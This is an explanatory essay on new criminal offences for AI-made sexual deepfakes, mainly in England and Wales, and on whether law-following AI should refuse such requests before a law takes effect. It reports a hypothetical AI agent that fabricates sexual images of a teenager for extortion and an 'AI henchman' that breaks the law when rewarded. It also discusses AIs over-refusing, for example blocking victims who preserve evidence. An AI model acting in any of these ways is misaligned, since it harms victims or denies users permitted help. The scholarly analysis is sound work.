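# New criminal offences for AI-generated sexual deepfakes and synthetic abuse material, and what they ask of AI that obeys the law

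## The new offences and the idea of an AI that obeys the law

An intimate deepfake is a synthetic or altered image that appears to show a real, identifiable person naked or in a sexual act. Since 2024 many countries have passed criminal laws against such images, though the laws differ considerably in which acts they cover. When the person shown is an adult, the wrong is usually the lack of consent. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is sexual abuse imagery of children that is wholly or partly computer-generated. Consent is irrelevant to it because a child cannot give consent. Many countries had banned possession of abuse imagery long before image generators existed, so legislators now mostly have to decide how far those bans extend and whether to cover the software as well.

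AI systems now perform much of the conduct these laws describe. A user types a request and a model produces the picture. The offences are therefore a practical test of a proposal from legal scholarship that an AI should refuse to do what the law forbids, even when its user wants it done.

### The acts a law can forbid

A "ban on deepfakes" can cover any of the following acts, and a legislature can pick one without the others.

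- Creating the image, even if nobody but the maker ever sees it.
- Requesting it from another person or from a service.
- Possessing a copy, whoever made it.
- Sharing it, whether with one recipient or with the public.
- Threatening to share it, even if the sender never follows through.
- Supplying the tool. A generator offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying software for producing illegal images, with no particular image in view.

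In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which several of these acts occur together. An AI agent working for criminals finds a 16-year-old who has made money in cryptocurrency, fabricates sexual images of him and threatens to send them to people he knows unless he pays. In their analysis, making the images is already a child pornography offence under US federal law, because the boy is an identifiable minor, and the threat is extortion. If the victim were thirty, the threat would still be extortion, but the child pornography statute would not apply, and whether making the images was also a crime would depend on the jurisdiction.

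### How an offence is built

To win a conviction, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence, meaning every fact its definition requires. Some elements concern conduct and its circumstances, such as that the accused shared an image, that it showed an identifiable person and that she had not consented. The mental element concerns what the accused intended, knew or believed. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for US legislatures, generally requires the accused to have acted "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently", depending on the offence, with respect to each material element.

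The words "each material element" matter because a person can have the required mental state for one element of an offence and lack it for another. Suppose a man forwards an intimate deepfake of a colleague in the honest but mistaken belief that she agreed to its circulation. He meant to share it, but if the statute requires him to have known that she did not consent, he has committed no offence, even though the harm to her is the same. Some statutes also require a purpose, such as causing distress, so two people can share the same file and only one of them commit an offence.

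Even when the prosecutor proves every element of the offence, the accused can be acquitted if a defence applies. Defences commonly protect people who handle the images for a proper reason, such as a police officer who keeps a copy as evidence.

Criminal law is also only one way to deal with these images. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, usually has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can send the offender to prison. In a civil case, the victim sues for compensation or for an order to take the image down, and in common-law countries she normally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Regulation may require platforms to assess risks or remove reported images within a fixed time, and the regulator can fine a company that fails to do so even if no user has committed a crime. The same image can fall under all three kinds of law, or give rise only to a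 civil claim.

A legislature enacts a provision when it completes the steps that turn a bill into law. Commencement, when the provision takes legal effect, may come months later. Conduct before commencement is not an offence under the provision.

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter published the proposal in the *Fordham Law Review*. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a human can do in front of a computer, and do it as well as an expert. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. The question is what a loyal agent does when breaking the law would serve the principal's interests.

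A law-following AI refuses both illegal orders and illegal means to a lawful end. O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", which treats the law as a matter of risk and reward. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because getting stopped would be far worse than losing a few minutes. An AI henchman will often behave well, but it will break the law when the reward is worth the risk. It also has some advantages over a human accomplice, since a plea bargain won't tempt it to testify and its principal may be able to erase its memory. They expect a market for such agents because every legal constraint makes it harder for principals to get what they want.

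They want developers to train agents with a general disposition to obey the law, rather than translate statutes into computer code one by one. Current models can read legislation in ordinary language and look up sources, so the agents would find out for themselves what the law requires, including when it changes.

Why the law, though, and not ethics? Developers already build ethical limits into their models, a practice known as value alignment, and O'Keefe and colleagues have no objection to some of it. They worry about who chooses the values. Their example is the episode in early 2024 when Google's Gemini image generator portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics concluded that the company's employees were imposing their politics on users. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars at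 Cambridge, separate four advantages of law as a constraint:

- legitimacy, because democratic legislatures enact it
- authority, because it comes from a small set of recognised sources, such as constitutions, statutes and case law
- precision, because legal prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones about what they require
- ways of resolving disputes, because courts can settle what an unclear rule means

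The legitimacy argument applies well to intimate deepfakes. A developer that bans them without a legal requirement can be accused of imposing its taste, and a statute largely answers that complaint. The other advantages look weaker for an offence that is only months old. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt might predict how a court would rule, but it has little basis for a prediction when no court has yet interpreted the statute. Authority is also less clear when one image model serves users in many countries and the recognised sources disagree.

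Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that laws lag behind social change and can carry the biases of dominant groups. She also sees a dilemma about interpretation. An agent that optimises for the letter of the law may do the closest thing to the prohibited act that the wording allows, while one that follows the spirit has to work out what the rule is for, which brings back the value judgements that law was supposed to replace. The concern about the letter of the law seems right for intimate images. A statute has to define "intimate", and a picture that falls just outside the definition may hurt the person shown as much as one that falls inside it. The concern about the spirit is somewhat overstated. Working out the purpose of a rule against sexual images made without consent is a much smaller job than working out what is good in general, because the legislature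 has already picked the harm. The lag is harder to answer, because before the offence exists, an AI whose only constraint is the law has no legal reason to refuse.

Obeying the law too strictly can also cause problems. The Lawfare proceedings note that people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automation can enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. An AI that read a possession offence without its defences might refuse to help a victim preserve evidence for the police. The proceedings also raise the possibility that an agent learns crude proxies for criminal intent, such as being male because men commit more violent crime, and then refuses a man's request when it would have granted a woman's. That could itself breach discrimination law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes be free to take some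 legal risk, but they leave open how much.

### Which laws, and which systems

They do not want agents to obey every law. Central parts of the criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) seem to them much more important than niche areas, but they leave the exact selection to further research. They find the case for law-obeying agents strongest where agents exercise government power, because legal immunities often shield officials and the state from lawsuits after the fact.

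Private individuals make most intimate deepfakes, so these are a marginal case for this argument. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think it obviously preferable that private users' agents follow the law. They stop short of saying that the state should prohibit agents that don't, because police and civil courts can already do a good deal to restrain private wrongdoers. That restraint seems less reliable for intimate deepfakes, because the maker may be anonymous, the victim may not find out for months, and damages can't remove the copies strangers have made.

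An image generator can also do far less than an agent that can do an expert's whole job. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that generative systems can produce content that would usually break the law if a human had produced it, but they concentrate on agents because agents can take a wider range of actions and so threaten a wider range of legally protected interests.

That is a reason for putting agents first, but not for exempting generators. It also fits some of the new offences better than others. Threatening a victim or posting a picture across several sites requires a system that can act in the world, but a generator completes the conduct part of a creation offence once it turns the request into a file. Industry practice already treats acting and generating together. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, barred them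 from illegal activity, including producing illegal content.

### What would be illegal if a human did it

A court cannot convict an AI model under any of these statutes, because criminal offences apply only to persons. In many legal systems that category includes companies, so the user can stand trial and sometimes the developer can too. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that, as the law stands, telling AIs to follow the law is like telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this a significant legal problem for the idea of AI that obeys the law.

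Their solution is to make AI agents "legal actors", entities that bear duties without necessarily having rights. Hernandez Delgado points to precedents in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which lack legal personality but hold separate assets and answer to a regulator. Until a legislature makes AI agents legal actors, the working test is whether a human who did the same thing, in the same situation and with the required state of mind, would probably be breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reaches a similar position on practical grounds, because agents that act in the world will behave in ways that either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

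The closest human comparison for an image model is a retoucher who takes the user's commission. If creating an intimate deepfake is an offence, she commits it by making the image, provided she has the required mental element. That condition is hard to apply to software, because scholars disagree about whether an AI can intend or know anything. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways around the problem without settling on one. A court could infer a state of mind from outward facts, as juries do with people, treating whatever a user typed in as something the system "knows" and the principal's instructions as evidence of what it "intends". It could also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, though with caution, since that text may not reflect how the model reached its result. Research into the inner workings of models may eventually help. Under the first approach,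 if a user mentions that the woman in the photograph has said no, the court could treat the system as knowing that she refused. It would have very little from which to infer that knowledge if the user supplied only the photograph.

### The crime-only version

Crime-only law-following is a narrower form of the idea, in which an AI treats only criminal prohibitions as binding. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose it, and their tentative list includes constitutional and tort law. The crime-only version is attractive because it restricts the AI less. Criminal law covers the conduct legislatures take most seriously, and an AI that refused every request that could conceivably lead to a lawsuit would not write unflattering biographies or harsh restaurant reviews.

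The drawback is that the system's behaviour depends heavily on whether an act is a crime. Suppose a country makes it a crime to share an intimate deepfake, but the person depicted can only sue over the making of one. A crime-only system there must refuse to post the picture but has no legal reason to refuse to make it. If the legislature then makes creation an offence, the system must refuse the same request it would have granted the day before the law took effect, though the injury to the woman depicted is the same. The broader version of law-following might have refused all along, if her civil claim counts as basic tort law. Repealing the offence would again leave the crime-only system with no legal reason to refuse. A new duty on platforms to take images down would not change what the system must refuse to create, since that duty binds the company and does not make creating the picture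 a crime.

The line is also less clear than the list of acts suggests, because criminal law generally punishes people who knowingly help with a crime as well as those who commit it. In the country where only sharing is an offence, if a user says he will post the picture tomorrow, making it for him may count as helping with that offence. A crime-only system that took this into account would refuse him but help a user who had the same plan and didn't mention it.

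## England and Wales: from sharing to creating and requesting

Until February 2026, the criminal law shared by England and Wales prohibited posting an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, but not making one. The law has widened in stages since 2015, and much of the argument has been about whether prosecutors should have to prove the accused's motive.

### The sharing offences

In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person shown and with intent to distress them. Newspapers called this revenge pornography. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *New guidance to prosecutors on revenge porn*, reported ten convictions in June and July of that year, after an early guilty plea in May. Courts had sentenced five of the ten by then, and only one of those five received an immediate prison sentence.

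The offence had two large gaps. It required intent to cause distress, which a man could deny if he had posted his former girlfriend's picture to impress his friends. The 2015 Act also excluded any image that was sexual only because somebody had altered it, so it did not cover a picture of one woman's face pasted onto another woman's body.

Section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which Parliament added through the Online Safety Act 2023, replaced that offence on 31 January 2024. It applies to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, and the words "appears to show" bring deepfakes in. The section contains four offences:

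- sharing the image intentionally, without the consent of the person shown and without a reasonable belief that she consents (up to six months in prison)
- sharing it without her consent in order to cause her alarm, distress or humiliation (up to two years)
- sharing it for somebody's sexual gratification, without her consent or a reasonable belief in it (up to two years)
- threatening to share it, with the intention that she or someone who knows her will fear that the threat is real, or recklessly as to whether they will (up to two years)

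Under section 66B, the basic crime no longer depends on a bad motive, but a bad motive makes the crime more serious. A court that isn't sure why a defendant posted the picture can acquit him of the more serious offence and convict him of the basic one. To convict someone of threatening to share a picture, the prosecutor need not prove that it exists, so a blackmailer who only pretends to have a deepfake is guilty too. But someone who made a deepfake and kept it to himself still committed no offence under this section.

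### Dropping the motive requirement

In April 2024, the Conservative government announced a new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Offenders would face a criminal record and an unlimited fine whether or not they meant to share the image, the BBC reported in *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence*. But the proposal still required a harmful motive, and it lapsed with the Criminal Justice Bill because of the July 2024 general election.

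The new Labour government had promised to legislate and planned to use its Crime and Policing Bill. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, pressed it to move sooner and to base the offence on consent alone. She had the support of Labour's Lord Browne of Ladyton, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Pannick, a barrister who sits as an independent. Ministers moved the offence into the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords, but their first draft kept the motive requirement. Under UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, an amendment paper of 22 January 2025, creating the image was a crime if the maker intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. A parallel version covered making it for sexual gratification.

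Six days later the government gave way. The minister, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, promised an offence with "no additional intent element", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). He gave his reasons at the Bill's final Lords stage on 5 February, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). He argued that creating such an image violates the privacy of the person shown, whatever the maker's purpose, and that an offence based on consent protects her better. Owen cited research by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, in which teenagers rated sexual deepfakes as worse than abuse with real images, partly because the victim may not know the image exists or who made it.

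The motive requirement also had practical problems. A man who made the images for money, for a bet or to try out some software might have had neither of the motives in the January draft. Even a man who did have one would have been hard to convict if he had shown nobody the picture and written nothing about it. The drawback of dropping the requirement is that a stalker and a student acting on a dare commit the same offence, and only the decision to prosecute and the sentence can reflect the difference between them. That seems acceptable, since the woman in the picture has lost the same control over her image either way.

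Owen also wanted to criminalise soliciting these images from others, a proposal she first raised in July 2024. Ponsonby agreed in principle but preferred to add the offence in the Commons. Pannick saw no reason to wait. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, he points out that the people who make the images are often abroad, so the law has to deter the customer in this country. The government dropped its opposition, and the final text replaced "soliciting" with "requesting".

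They disagreed about prison too. Ponsonby wanted creation to carry only a fine, because prosecutors could add imprisonable charges such as threatening to share. Owen answered that a woman who knows her partner has made deepfakes of her lives under threat even if he never says anything. She also complained that the law punished fly-tipping more heavily. The enacted offence allows imprisonment, as she wanted. The Bill became law in June 2025, but ministers did not bring the new offences into force until 6 February 2026.

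### The creation offence, element by element

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserts sections 66E to 66H into the 2003 Act. Under section 66E, someone who intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person is guilty if that person has not agreed to it and the creator has no reasonable belief that they have.

The other person must be real. Elsewhere in the 2003 Act, an image of an imaginary person counts as an image of a person, but the 2025 Act excludes these sections from that rule. Section 66E therefore does not cover a generated image of a naked adult who resembles no real person.

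A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of the person but is not one, or is not only one. This excludes a cartoon or painting that nobody would take for a photograph, however cruel. The image must also appear to show an adult, judged by the predominant impression it gives, even if some physical features look younger than 18. If the predominant impression is of a child, prosecutors use the separate and more serious offences on indecent images of children. Stored data counts as an image if a device can convert it into one, so the maker need not have opened the file.

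Finally, the image must appear to show the person in an intimate state, a term that section 66E borrows from section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. It includes sexual acts, anything else that a reasonable person would consider sexual, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and using the toilet. Body parts count as exposed if they are covered only by underwear, visible through wet or transparent clothing, or behind an object or digital blur about the size of underwear or smaller. The definition excludes things that people ordinarily see in public, but this exclusion does not apply to images of breastfeeding.

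That exception can determine whether requesting an image of someone in swimwear is an offence. Milmo and Gentleman, in *How the law protects victims of deepfakes*, quote Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University and an expert on pornography regulation, who thinks the prompt "bikini" on its own would not strictly fall within the law. That looks right, because anyone can see a bikini on a beach. A request for a transparent bikini would probably fall within the law.

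Cropping or brightening an existing intimate photograph, or changing the wallpaper behind the person, does not count as creation and is not an offence under section 66E. This exception does not apply if the new version shows a sexual act, an exposed body part or another person that the original did not. The drafting is less clear when somebody edits a photograph of a woman in her underwear to show her naked. The statute already treats her breasts as "exposed" in the original, so a defence lawyer could argue that the edit reveals nothing new. A court would probably reject that argument, since the original did not show her bare body.

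Consent can be general or specific, so a performer who lets a studio generate intimate images of her need not approve each one. If the person did not consent, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused did not reasonably believe she had. The court considers all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out. An honest but mistaken belief that a colleague consented is not enough without reasonable grounds, and a clothed photograph from her social media page does not provide them.

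A defendant can still avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he had a reasonable excuse. This defence matters only after the prosecutor has proved that he created the image deliberately, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, which leaves few honest excuses. Owen tried to remove the defence because she feared that courts would read it in ways Parliament had not intended and let abusers go free. Ponsonby replied that nobody can foresee every circumstance as the technology develops. One example might be a researcher who makes test images for deepfake detection software, though she could usually find volunteers. Parliament kept the defence, but the Secretary of State must review how it operates and publish a report by 5 February 2028, two years after commencement.

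### The request offence

Section 66F makes it an offence to request a purported intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The request can be general or specific. It is also an offence to ask that such an image, if created, include or leave out something in particular. If one man on a forum requests an image and another suggests a pose, both are guilty. Conduct that others could reasonably take as a request also counts, such as accepting an offer to make the image.

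The relevant consent is consent to the request. A woman who agrees that her partner may ask one particular artist for an intimate image of her has not agreed to him posting the same request publicly.

The offence is complete once the request is made, whether or not anyone produces an image and wherever the recipient is. Someone who asks an artist in another country for such an image therefore commits the offence even if the artist refuses. The reasonable-excuse defence, the review and the maximum penalty are the same as for creation.

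### A user in Leeds

Suppose a man in Leeds finds a colleague's photograph on the company website, uploads it to an image model and instructs it to show her undressed. The model returns a realistic picture. He shows it to nobody, and she doesn't know it exists.

The Act does not define a creator, but a user who prompts a model to make an image probably counts as one. The model cannot be guilty, because it is not a person. The user could argue that he only asked and the software did the creating, but this argument is weak. When Ponsonby introduced the offence, he described technology that makes it increasingly easy for individuals to create these images, which makes sense only if the user is the creator. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Rape and Sexual Offences*, gives the aim as tackling AI-generated deepfakes. If prompting a model were not creating, section 66E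 would not cover the main conduct it was written for.

The older law on indecent images of children supports the same answer. The Crown Prosecution Service, citing *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), explains that "making" an image under that law must be a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, indecent. The law firm Reeds, in *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law*, says that a person normally makes an image by intentionally causing a computer to create it, and thinks that AI does not automatically change this. This is only an analogy, because the two offences are in different statutes and use different verbs.

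Reeds also sees room for dispute when a prompt was vague or non-sexual and the output was unexpected. That would matter under section 66E too. If the man in Leeds asked for an image of his colleague in an evening dress and the model produced one in which the dress was transparent, he did not intentionally create an intimate image. If he then submitted the same prompt twenty more times because he liked the result, a court could easily infer that he intended to create one.

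The company that runs the model is a person in law, and its servers produced the file. Section 66D protects internet service providers from being treated as sharers. Section 66E uses the same definition of an intimate state but does not include that protection, so the company would have to rely on the mental element to avoid conviction. Nobody there intended to make an image of this woman or knew that she existed, which will usually be enough for an acquittal under section 66E. A separate, newer offence, section 66I, covers people who make or supply tools for creating such images.

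It is less clear whether the man has also committed the request offence. Section 66F covers a request "directed to a particular person or persons", or one he makes available to one or more persons, and software is not a person. The drafting history also suggests that the peers had human makers in mind. The explanation of Owen's amendment in the UK Parliament paper refers to defendants who "solicit another" to create the image. The messages she described to the Lords came from men who had posted clothed photographs of women and asked for sexual versions.

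The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance covers both offences in one paragraph and does not discuss AI prompts. The law firm Lawtons, in *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, thinks people who ask an AI for such images commit the request offence, whereas SWGfL, a charity that supports victims of online abuse, describes the offence as requesting that "someone else creates" the image.

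Some prompts could arguably fall within the section. In English statutes "person" normally includes a company, so a prompt to an online service might be a request to the company behind it. That reading is strained when no employee reads the prompt, and it would make guilt depend on whether the model runs on a company's server or on the user's own laptop. A prompt posted publicly on a social network is more likely to qualify, because other people can read it and the section covers requests available to people generally. For a private prompt, SWGfL's description seems closer to the section's wording.

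Whether a private prompt counts as a request matters mainly when the model refuses. If the model complies, section 66E covers the user anyway and carries the same penalty. Someone who tries to commit a crime and fails is often guilty of an attempt, but the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 does not cover offences that only a magistrates' court can try, such as the one in section 66E. So if a private prompt is not a request, a user whose prompt is refused has committed no offence under these sections, and the refusal has prevented one. If it is a request, he was guilty as soon as he sent it, and the refusal only stops him from committing a second offence. A law-following model should refuse either way, but refusing may not keep its user within the law.

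The problem is clearer with an AI agent that can contact people. Suppose the man tells it to order the picture from a freelancer overseas. Once the agent sends the order, a person has received the request, and cancelling a minute later would not undo the offence, so the agent has to refuse before it contacts anyone.

### Penalties and time limits

Only magistrates' courts try the creation and request offences. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both, and the maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks if a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 came into force. The court can also take away the image and any device that contains it. After a conviction for requesting, this power also covers any purported intimate image of the same person that the offender obtained through the request, even if it is not the one he asked for. The Crown Prosecution Service has reminded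 prosecutors to ask for such orders in intimate image cases, so that offenders do not keep the pictures on their phones.

Prosecutors normally have six months from an offence to start a case in a magistrates' court, but a victim may not learn of the image for a year. Section 66H therefore gives prosecutors up to three years from the offence, provided they start the case within six months of having enough evidence. If a victim discovers an image two years after it was made, prosecutors can still charge the person who made it. After four years, it is too late to charge them with making it, although posting it then would be a new offence of sharing.

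### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, leaves the elements of the creating and requesting offences unchanged, but its Schedule 13 extends the longer time limit to the basic sharing offence. That offence would otherwise keep the ordinary six-month limit, even though sharing usually does more damage than private creation. The schedule also adds offences of taking an intimate photograph without consent and of copying one that the sender made viewable only for a limited time.

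The 2026 Act applies section 76 of the 2003 Act to sharing, taking and copying intimate images, but not to creating or requesting them. Section 76 treats consent as absent when the accused deceived someone about the nature or purpose of the act, or got their agreement by impersonating someone they knew. If a man tells a colleague that he needs her photograph for a harmless project, she agrees to let him "make some pictures", and he makes intimate images of her, the prosecutor will have to argue from the ordinary meaning of consent that she never agreed to those images.

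These amendments may not apply yet. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives the Act's effective date as 29 June 2026, but in late July the government's legislation website still marked Schedule 13's changes to the 2003 Act as not in force. The firm also describes a new power for courts to order offenders to delete intimate images or take them down, and a further offence of disobeying such an order.

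### Enforcement so far

English courts have sent people to prison over deepfakes, but the better-documented cases concern images that the offender posted. Brandon Tyler, from Braintree in Essex, received five years in 2025 after posting deepfake pornography of women he knew. *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women*, published by the barristers' chambers 2KBW in July 2026, describes the case of a man who also knew the women in the images. Hampshire police learned of the website carrying the images in January 2024, when a woman reported photographs from her wedding day that had been doctored to show her naked or in lingerie. The site had carried more than a hundred images of her.

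Both cases began well before section 66E took effect, so they offer little evidence of how it works. It is unclear whether anyone has yet been convicted under section 66E or 66F. Reports of arrests do not establish that anyone has, because police can arrest on suspicion and many arrests never lead to a charge.

Enforcement is likely to be difficult because nobody is likely to report an image that never leaves the maker's laptop. Many cases will probably come to light only when police seize a device for another reason or when the maker shares the image. If the maker has shared it, the more serious sharing offences may also apply.

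Prosecutors also have to establish when the accused made the image. They can still use since-repealed offences for posts from before 31 January 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*, but there is no earlier offence for creation. If a file has no reliable date and the accused claims that he made it in 2025, the prosecutor has to disprove this.

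## The 232 days before the English creation offence took effect

The creation offence became law on 19 June 2025, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* received Royal Assent, but it did not take effect until 6 February 2026. During the 232 days in between, a man who asked an image model to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph was asking for something that Parliament had voted to ban but the criminal law still allowed. Should a law-following AI have refused him?

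### From Royal Assent to commencement

Some provisions of the Act came into force automatically. Others, including the deepfake offences in section 138, could not take effect until a minister made regulations. In July 2025 the government published a commencement plan with four main stages. The examples it listed included digital identity services and a national underground register. Section 138 was not listed, but the government warned that the list was incomplete.

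Members of the House of Lords had already begun asking when the offences would take effect. The Ministry of Justice first replied on 16 July, promising commencement "in due course" (*Intimate Image Abuse*, 2025). Answering the next question in November, a justice minister, Levitt (2025), said in *Intimate Image Abuse* that the government would commence the offences "as soon as practicable", taking into account the effect on the criminal justice system. By 1 December, four sets of regulations had brought other parts of the Act into force, but not section 138.

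In January 2026, sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, caused public anger, and ministers began to hurry. On 9 January the government said that it would criminalise creation "in the coming weeks" (Figueiredo, *UK govt presses Ofcom on X's Grok*, 2026). Three days later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons that the offence would come into force "this week" (Hansard, *Social Media*, 2026). But on 15 January a junior justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, signed the Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), which set the date at 6 February.

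The same day, Davies-Jones (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons Justice Committee. In *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, she cited the intense public concern of recent weeks and the need to stamp out the conduct before it became entrenched. She promised to keep the offences under review but did not explain why they had waited since June. Four days later, Levitt (2026) gave an explanation in *Intimate Image Abuse*, replying to a peer who had asked for one. She said that ministers commence many criminal provisions by regulations so that the justice system has time to prepare. She called the 21 days between signature and commencement standard practice for new offences, although the interval was actually 22 days.

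That is plausible in general, since police need guidance and courts need capacity. But ministers never named a task that took seven months, and once they came under pressure, they needed only about three weeks. On the day the offence took effect, the End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed it in *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) and said that many women and girls had been harmed during the delay.

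### Three rules

An AI could treat a law that is on its way in at least three ways.

- **Law in force.** It refuses only what a provision already in force forbids.
- **Enacted law.** It also refuses what an enacted provision will forbid once it commences.
- **Likely bills.** It also refuses what a bill would forbid, if the bill will probably pass.

The second and third rules are forms of advance compliance, which means acting as if a prohibition already applied. The table shows how all three rules apply to the man with his colleague's photograph, assuming that he will keep the picture to himself, that the colleague is an adult and that the AI has no other reason to refuse.

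| Date | Event | Law in force | Enacted law | Likely bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Government announces an offence that requires a harmful motive | Allow | Allow | Refuse if he reveals such a motive |
| Mid-2024 | The proposal lapses because of the election | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Late January 2025 | Government accepts an offence based on consent alone | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
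| 19 June 2025 | Royal Assent | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 February 2026 | Commencement | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The likely-bills rule, under which an AI follows bills that will probably pass, works badly here. In April 2024 a government with a Commons majority backed the proposal, and most forecasters would have expected it to become law, but it never did. An AI following this rule would have started refusing some users that spring, stopped in the summer and started again the following January under a different test.

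The rule would also have missed the proposal that came closest to the eventual law. Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge* records that her bill to criminalise creating or soliciting these images had its first reading on 6 September 2024. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support, so an AI would have been right to think this one unlikely to pass. Less than ten months later, Parliament had enacted both of the deepfake offences she proposed, but in a different bill.

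Ministerial promises are not much easier to use. Hansard's *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2025) records that on 7 January 2025 a minister promised new offences of taking intimate images without consent. Parliament did not enact them until April 2026.

The law-in-force rule was easy to misapply in January 2026. In her statement of 12 January, Kendall said that people who create such images "are committing a criminal offence", but creating such images of adults would not become an offence for more than three weeks. Later in the same debate she said that creating them was "going to be illegal". Her Conservative opponent listed the 2025 Act among the laws that already existed. The law firm Wiggin told its readers that the offence had come into force "last week", apparently because it assumed Kendall's timetable had been met. An AI that relied on any of these sources could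 have had the date wrong, though the regulations give it in one sentence.

### Arguments for and against refusing early

The case for the enacted-law rule begins with the view, in Lawfare's proceedings, that democratically enacted law has legitimacy. Commencement adds little to that legitimacy, because both Houses had approved the offence by June 2025 and the minister signed the regulations seven months later without another vote. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems comply with rules "developed through legitimate institutions and processes", and the text of section 138 had completed the parliamentary process by June.

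Opponents can answer that Parliament also enacted section 142, which let ministers choose the start date, when it could have set a date itself or made the offence start on Royal Assent. On this view, an AI that refused in July 2025 would have followed the section creating the offence but ignored section 142. Enacting a provision also doesn't guarantee that it will take effect. The provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 that would raise the maximum sentence for this offence is still not in force more than twenty years later.

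Levitt's reasons for the delay, though, all concerned police, prosecutors and courts, who need time before they can enforce an offence. They didn't apply to the man with the photograph, who needed no time to stop. Lawfare's proceedings describe law-following design as a way of preventing illegal acts instead of punishing them afterwards, and a model can decline a request without taking up court time.

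Some other delays in the same Act are meant to give organisations time to prepare. For example, organisations that hold personal data have to set up a process for handling complaints, but the government planned to wait about a year before commencing that duty. An AI agent doing office work for a small firm would be wrong to treat the process as compulsory from Royal Assent, because the firm would lose time that the government had deliberately allowed. So the enacted-law rule is sensible for deepfakes but too broad to apply to all legislation.

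A second argument for refusing early is that the harm is indeed the same the day before commencement as the day after. But it was also the same in 2023, before anyone had proposed the offence, and it is the same today in countries with no such law, so the argument applies with or without legislation. An AI that refuses because of the harm is following an ethical rule, which its developer can adopt without waiting for a law, as several had already done for intimate deepfakes. Supporters of advance compliance might reply that enactment, unlike a developer's opinion, settles whether the harm is serious enough to justify a ban. That reply applies only from enactment on 19 June 2025, so it does not support acting on bills.

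Developers may also need time to change a deployed model. The regulations gave 22 days' notice, and Kendall's original timetable would have given less than a week, which is tight if a developer has to retrain and test a model. Starting to refuse a week late is also worse than starting a week early, because a late model helps its users commit crimes, while an early one denies a few users a picture they had no good reason to want. But a developer can often change a model's instructions or add a filter without retraining it, and an agent that tracks changes in the law for itself, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect, can presumably also tell when they take effect. The practical argument therefore justifies refusing a few weeks early, once the date is known, but not 232 days early.

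Opponents also say that people are entitled to rely on the law as it stands. This argument is weak for intimate deepfakes, because hardly anyone had a legitimate plan that depended on making one before February. It is much stronger for ordinary commercial law, where a business may want to complete a lawful sale before the rules change and a refusal could cost it money.

The most serious objection to the likely-bills rule is political. In January 2025 ministers and peers were still arguing about whether the offence should require a motive. An AI that enforced either version would have taken a side in front of millions of users, some of whom opposed the bill. The rule would also give ministers a new power. If AI systems act on bills that are likely to pass, a government with a secure majority can change what they do by announcing a bill, and has less reason to finish passing it. O'Keefe and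 colleagues have a similar worry about a single district court judge changing the interpretation of a law for every law-following AI at once, and suggest that randomly chosen panels should decide such cases. A ministerial announcement could have the same effect without a court's reasoning to support it.

A defender of the likely-bills rule could restrict it to bills that have passed both Houses and need only Royal Assent. That would meet most of these objections, but it would make the rule almost the same as the enacted-law rule.

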